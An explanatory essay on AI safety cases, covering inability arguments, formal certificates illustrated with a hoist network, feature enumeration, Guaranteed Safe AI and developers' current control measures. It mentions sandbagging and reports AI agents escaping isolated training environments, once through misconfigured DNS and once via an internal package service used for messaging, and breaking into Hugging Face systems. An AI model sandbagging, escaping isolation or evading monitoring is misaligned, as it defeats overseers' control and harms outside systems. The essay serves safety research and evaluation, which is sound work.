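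The developer first describes how the model could cause harm. Each of these risk models combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI system helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

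Next, the developer replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system. Experts estimate how well attackers at different skill levels would do, or researchers measure this in experiments with people. These figures set the score at which the model would count as dangerous.

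Finally, the developer tries to get the model's best performance on the test. The most demanding standard requires repeatedly improving the prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning the model on successful examples until further effort barely improves the score. If the score stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide the dangerous help.

In this argument, "cannot" means that the model did not produce the behavior when evaluators tried hard to elicit it. Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. A developer in a hurry to release may choose tasks that its model happens to do badly. A hostile government may have better training data than the evaluators. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For entirely new kinds of attack, their template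 relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline, rather than on testing.

The argument also weakens as models improve. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* recommends less confidence as test scores approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the threshold or the test then matter more. *Safety Cases* describes tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially strong evidence when models are weak, but expects them to stop working for systems that can do half of all cognitive work, since such systems would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a broader inability argument, with a red line for each dangerous capability, but does not claim that it would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

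Goemans and colleagues name mathematical proofs as one kind of evidence that a safety case can contain, but their template uses other kinds. A proof would need a formula for "helps a non-expert find a vulnerability", which nobody has.

### A worked argument for a hoist

Certificates are easier to use for a narrow component whose harmful outputs are easy to describe. Suppose a factory hoist uses the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) to set its speed. The joystick position x runs from -1 (fully down) to 1 (fully up), y is the speed in meters per second, and a separate switch sets the direction. The engineers believe a load can swing and hit a worker if the speed reaches 1.5. Query A is whether y can reach 1.5 for x between -1 and 1. It is UNSAT, and its certificate is the Farkas vector (1, 1, 1).

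The top claim is that the hoist's speed control will not make a load swing into a worker. The table breaks this claim into six subclaims.

| Subclaim | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| A load swings dangerously only at 1.5 m/s or more | Tests with real loads | A sudden reversal at a lower speed also makes the load swing |
| The joystick value stays between -1 and 1 | Sensor specifications | A faulty joystick sends 1.6, and y is 1.6 |
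| No x between -1 and 1 makes y reach 1.5 | The certificate | The checker has a bug |
| The hoist runs the certified weights | A comparison of the installed file with the certified one | A technician fine-tunes the network for a faster response, which raises the output weights from 1 to 1.6 |
| The hoist's arithmetic is close enough to the proof's | An analysis of rounding errors | Errors add 0.5 or more to y |
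| Nothing else can set the speed | A review of the software and wiring | A maintenance app sends speeds directly to the motor |

The certificate supports only the third subclaim. An engineer can support some of the others with simple additions. For example, one line of code can replace any joystick value above 1 with 1 and any value below -1 with -1, so a faulty sensor can't give the network an input outside the region. This would be much harder if the input were a camera image, because no short program can check whether an image belongs to the set of scenes the engineers had in mind.

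After fine-tuning, the engineer needs to run a new check but doesn't always need to search for a new proof. As long as both output weights stay below 1.5, y stays below 1.5 too, and the engineer can easily adapt the old multipliers. But a large network that its developer updates every few weeks might need a new proof from scratch after each update.

The first subclaim is the most dangerous to get wrong, because the certificate remains valid even if the company chose the wrong condition. Suppose the operator moves the joystick quickly from fully down to fully up. The speed falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so it never comes near 1.5, but the load jerks violently. Query A covers only one joystick position at a time, so it cannot express this hazard. The company would need another query about how fast the speed can change, together with a model of how the joystick moves.

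The last subclaim is also hard to establish. In September 2026, an AI agent sent questions to an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had cut off from the internet. It did so through a misconfigured DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. Even a correct proof that ordinary web traffic could not leave the environment would not have prevented this.

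A little arithmetic shows how much a certificate can add to the whole argument. Suppose a reviewer is 98% confident in each of the five other subclaims and treats them as independent. Confidence in the top claim then cannot exceed 0.98^5, or about 90%, even if the third subclaim is certain. If testing had already made the reviewer 99% confident in the third subclaim, the certificate raises the total only from 89.5% to 90.4%. If testing had justified only 70%, the certificate raises the total from 63% to 90%. (Real subclaims are rarely independent. A careless company may get several wrong at once.)

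### The same claim from an account of the mechanism

An engineer could also support the third subclaim by explaining how the network works. The first unit measures how far the joystick is above its center position, the second measures how far it is below, and the output adds the two. The speed is therefore the joystick's distance from the center, which is at most 1. The engineer could support this explanation by reading the weights, running the network at several joystick positions and switching off each unit in turn.

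In a network this small, the account is also a proof, because it covers every weight. Accounts of larger networks usually leave something out. Suppose the hoist's network had 500 units, and the account predicted the speed to within 0.05 at every position the engineer tried. At some untested position, the unexplained part of the network might still add 0.6 and bring the speed to 1.6. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues limit how much the unexplained part can change the output over a whole region of inputs, but finding them requires a verifier.

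The account can still help with subclaims that the certificate does not settle. The account shows that the fully up and fully down positions produce the same speed, so the engineer might wonder what happens when the operator switches between them. The table compares the two kinds of evidence.

| Question | Certificate | Account of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Can y reach 1.5 at an untested position? | No | Not if the account is complete |
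| Is 1.5 m/s the right limit? | Open | Open, but the account may suggest other hazards |
| What happens if the joystick sends 1.6? | Open | y is probably 1.6 |
| What happens after fine-tuning? | Open until somebody checks the new weights | The engineer can predict the effect of simple changes |
| Does the hoist's arithmetic match? | Open | Open |
| Can anything else set the speed? | Open | Open |
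| How can an outsider confirm the result? | By running a small checker | By repeating the analysis and judging it |

The difference would be smaller if the certificate came with a readable explanation. For example, the minimal core of Query A shows that both joystick limits matter, so an engineer who saw it would know to worry about a faulty joystick.

### Whether negative explanations suit safety cases better

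The case for negative explanations starts from safety claims that cover every run of a system. For example, "This hoist will not swing a load into a worker" covers every joystick movement in the hoist's lifetime. A test or an attribution covers only the runs somebody has examined, and an accident or an attacker may cause one that nobody has. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that evaluations can therefore prove the presence of problems but not their absence. A valid certificate is the right kind of evidence for such a claim.

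Certificates also hold up well when somebody has a reason to mislead the evaluators, which matters more as commercial pressure grows. A model can sandbag on a capture-the-flag challenge, but its behavior during the test can't change a proof about its weights. A developer can choose proxy tasks that suit its model, and the regulator may need experts to notice. With a certificate, the regulator can write the query and run the checker without trusting the developer's staff or software.

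But a certificate covers only harms that somebody has specified, and people who write safety cases often overlook some. Clymer and colleagues cite the official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft. The review proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which concentrate on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a risk case alongside each safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that the British Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Whatever the format, somebody has to look for hazards that nobody has specified yet, and an account of what the model does helps them much more than an UNSAT answer.

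Certificates also provide little information about severity. Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but a behavior query has only two answers. Query A treats a speed of 1.49 as acceptable and 1.5 as unacceptable. If the answer is SAT, a single triggering input does not show how often the hoist would run too fast or how badly it might injure someone. Proving a limit is more informative, because a proof that the speed never exceeds 1 also shows how large the margin is.

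Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests. They criticize many advanced AI safety cases for arguing only that nobody found a serious problem with the finished model. A certificate is much stronger evidence than an unsuccessful search for problems, but one produced only after training has part of the same weakness. It shows that this version lacks the behavior but not which design decision prevented it, so the developer learns little about whether the next version will lack it too. Certified training is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want, because the developer deliberately makes the network easy to verify.

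The most practical objection is that verifiers are far from able to handle frontier models, so a company that insisted on proofs about such a model's behavior would have nothing to submit.

The other objections matter more when the possible harms are harder to list beforehand. A hoist can hurt people in a limited number of ways, and engineers have seen most of them. For a general-purpose chatbot, any list will be incomplete, and many of its entries, such as manipulation, have no precise definition. Certificates are therefore least useful for the systems whose unknown harms cause the most concern.

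### Listing every feature of a model

Some researchers have hoped to rule out harmful behaviors by listing every feature of a model, meaning every concept that its internal activations represent, and checking the list for dangerous ones, such as an intention to deceive the user. If the list were complete and included no such feature, the model would lack the mechanism for that behavior on every input. Interpretability researchers call this approach *enumerative safety*.

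A change to the hoist's network shows why an almost complete list is not enough. If we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(60x - 59.4), the speed becomes y = h1 + h2 + h3. The new unit is active only in the last hundredth of the joystick's upward travel. At x = 1 it adds 0.6, so the hoist runs at 1.6 meters per second. If every joystick position is equally likely, the unit is active for 0.5% of inputs and accounts for only 0.3% of the average speed.

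A list containing only h1 and h2 would therefore look nearly perfect by any average measure, but it would omit the only unit that makes the hoist dangerous. This omission invalidates a claim that the dangerous behavior is absent, though it doesn't matter when explaining an ordinary run at x = 0.5. A verifier would find the problem, because Query A is SAT for the new network.

Feature lists for real models are much less complete. In 2024, Anthropic researchers extracted several such lists from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million features but covered only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though the model could name all of them. A list could omit a rarely used dangerous concept for the same reason it omits a rarely mentioned borough.

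Even a complete list of features would not settle whether the model can misbehave. A model that can warn people about scams probably has to represent scams, so the list for any capable model will contain alarming entries whether or not the model misbehaves. Features that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. In the original hoist network, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 are both normal, but together they would produce a speed of 2. Showing that the two never occur together requires answering a behavior query, so the list does not replace a verifier.

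AISI gives interpretability a more modest role in its plans for safety cases. Researchers could use it to detect misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend), and a red team could test the detector's reliability by trying to make it fail. Such an argument again depends on how hard the red team searched for failures.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The hoist's certificate concerns a speed, while the company cares about a swinging load. The Guaranteed Safe AI program aims to bring the connection between the two into the proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components:

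- a **world model**, which describes how the system affects its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a proof certificate or a limit on the probability of harm. For the hoist, the world model would describe the cable, the load and the places where people stand. The specification might require the load to stay at least one meter from anyone. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of joystick movements brings the load any closer. Unlike the certificate for Query A, this proof would fail if a sudden reversal could swing the load into a worker.

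A world model can leave out some details. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If nobody knows exactly how far the cable stretches, the model can allow for more stretch than will ever occur. This resembles the relaxations that network verifiers use.

The company still has to assume that the world model is right. Engineers can test the world model for a hoist with weights and measuring tapes. For a chatbot, the world model would have to cover what millions of people might do after reading the chatbot's answers, and a version broad enough to be true might allow almost anything. To address this kind of worry, *Provably safe systems* proposes starting with properties that are easy to specify, for example in cybersecurity.

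The same paper argues that a powerful AI could search for the proofs, and people would only have to understand the specification and a checker of perhaps a few hundred lines. This part of the plan looks more realistic than it did in 2023. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has since used a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But a better prover can't find a short proof if none exists, and it can't determine whether the company has specified the right thing.

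Developers who lack a proof about a network could replace the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, includes verifiable program synthesis, in which researchers turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that they can verify. This works only for skills that people can write down, which include steering a rocket but not recognizing a face. The agenda also lists building systems from small verified components, and it notes that formal world models are still hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models from experience and correct them when they don't match what happens. Its evidence comes from research on separate parts of the problem.

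Skeptics mostly question whether formal methods can work on frontier models. AISI reports that advocates consider formal proofs necessary for sufficient safety, but that most frontier developers don't use them and it is unclear whether the proofs can scale. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose networks, because engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software.

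*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every safe behavior once behaviors become complex enough. Such a verifier would be incomplete, leaving some safe behaviors uncertified, which could make it burdensome to use. The theorem doesn't affect soundness, so it gives no reason to distrust the certificates the verifier does issue.

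### What developers and regulators rely on now

OpenAI has moved toward safety cases in 2026, but not toward proofs about its models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

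OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the company's reliance instead on training that aligns the model with the developer's intentions, isolation from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the isolation, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A safety review covers both the model and its safeguards before staff can use the model, and again before release.

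In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a control argument during research, and trustworthiness becomes more important at release. Much of the support comes from attempts by people and models to defeat the safeguards. None of the four layers is a proof that a model cannot produce a behavior, and no frontier developer appears to have published a safety case that cites such a proof.

Proofs might be more practical for the software around the model. A rule about which addresses a training environment may contact is precise, and the program that enforces it is far smaller than a frontier model. But the proof would have to cover more than one program. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached the internet through an internal service for software packages, which separate agents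 had also used to leave each other messages. A useful proof would have had to cover that service as well as the more obvious routes to the internet.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of causing serious harm. Westover expects companies and auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments instead, so that dangerous development continues with their approval. A relevant proof would be a more principled basis, but none exists for these models. Habli and colleagues favor safety cases but acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that they are effective, even in conventional industries.

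Aviation is much better placed to use certificates. Safety cases are already routine there. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had one in a standard diagram format. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the industry's main software standard, has let developers replace some tests of conventional software with formal analysis. The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks are similar to the hoist in that their inputs are a few physical quantities with known limits, their weights stay fixed, and engineers can write down many of the advisories that would be dangerous. But Katz and colleagues verified an early prototype against a list of properties, which is far from certifying a complete aircraft.

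Habli and colleagues contrast safety cases for narrow AI with those for frontier models. Safety cases for narrow AI usually concern a specific task in a specific place, such as detecting pedestrians from a car, and standards for cars, healthcare or aircraft often shape them. Safety cases for frontier models concern what a model is capable of, apart from any particular use. This makes certificates harder to apply, because without a particular use to limit the inputs, the company would have to make its claim about all of them, and many modern networks can produce practically any output if every input vector is allowed.
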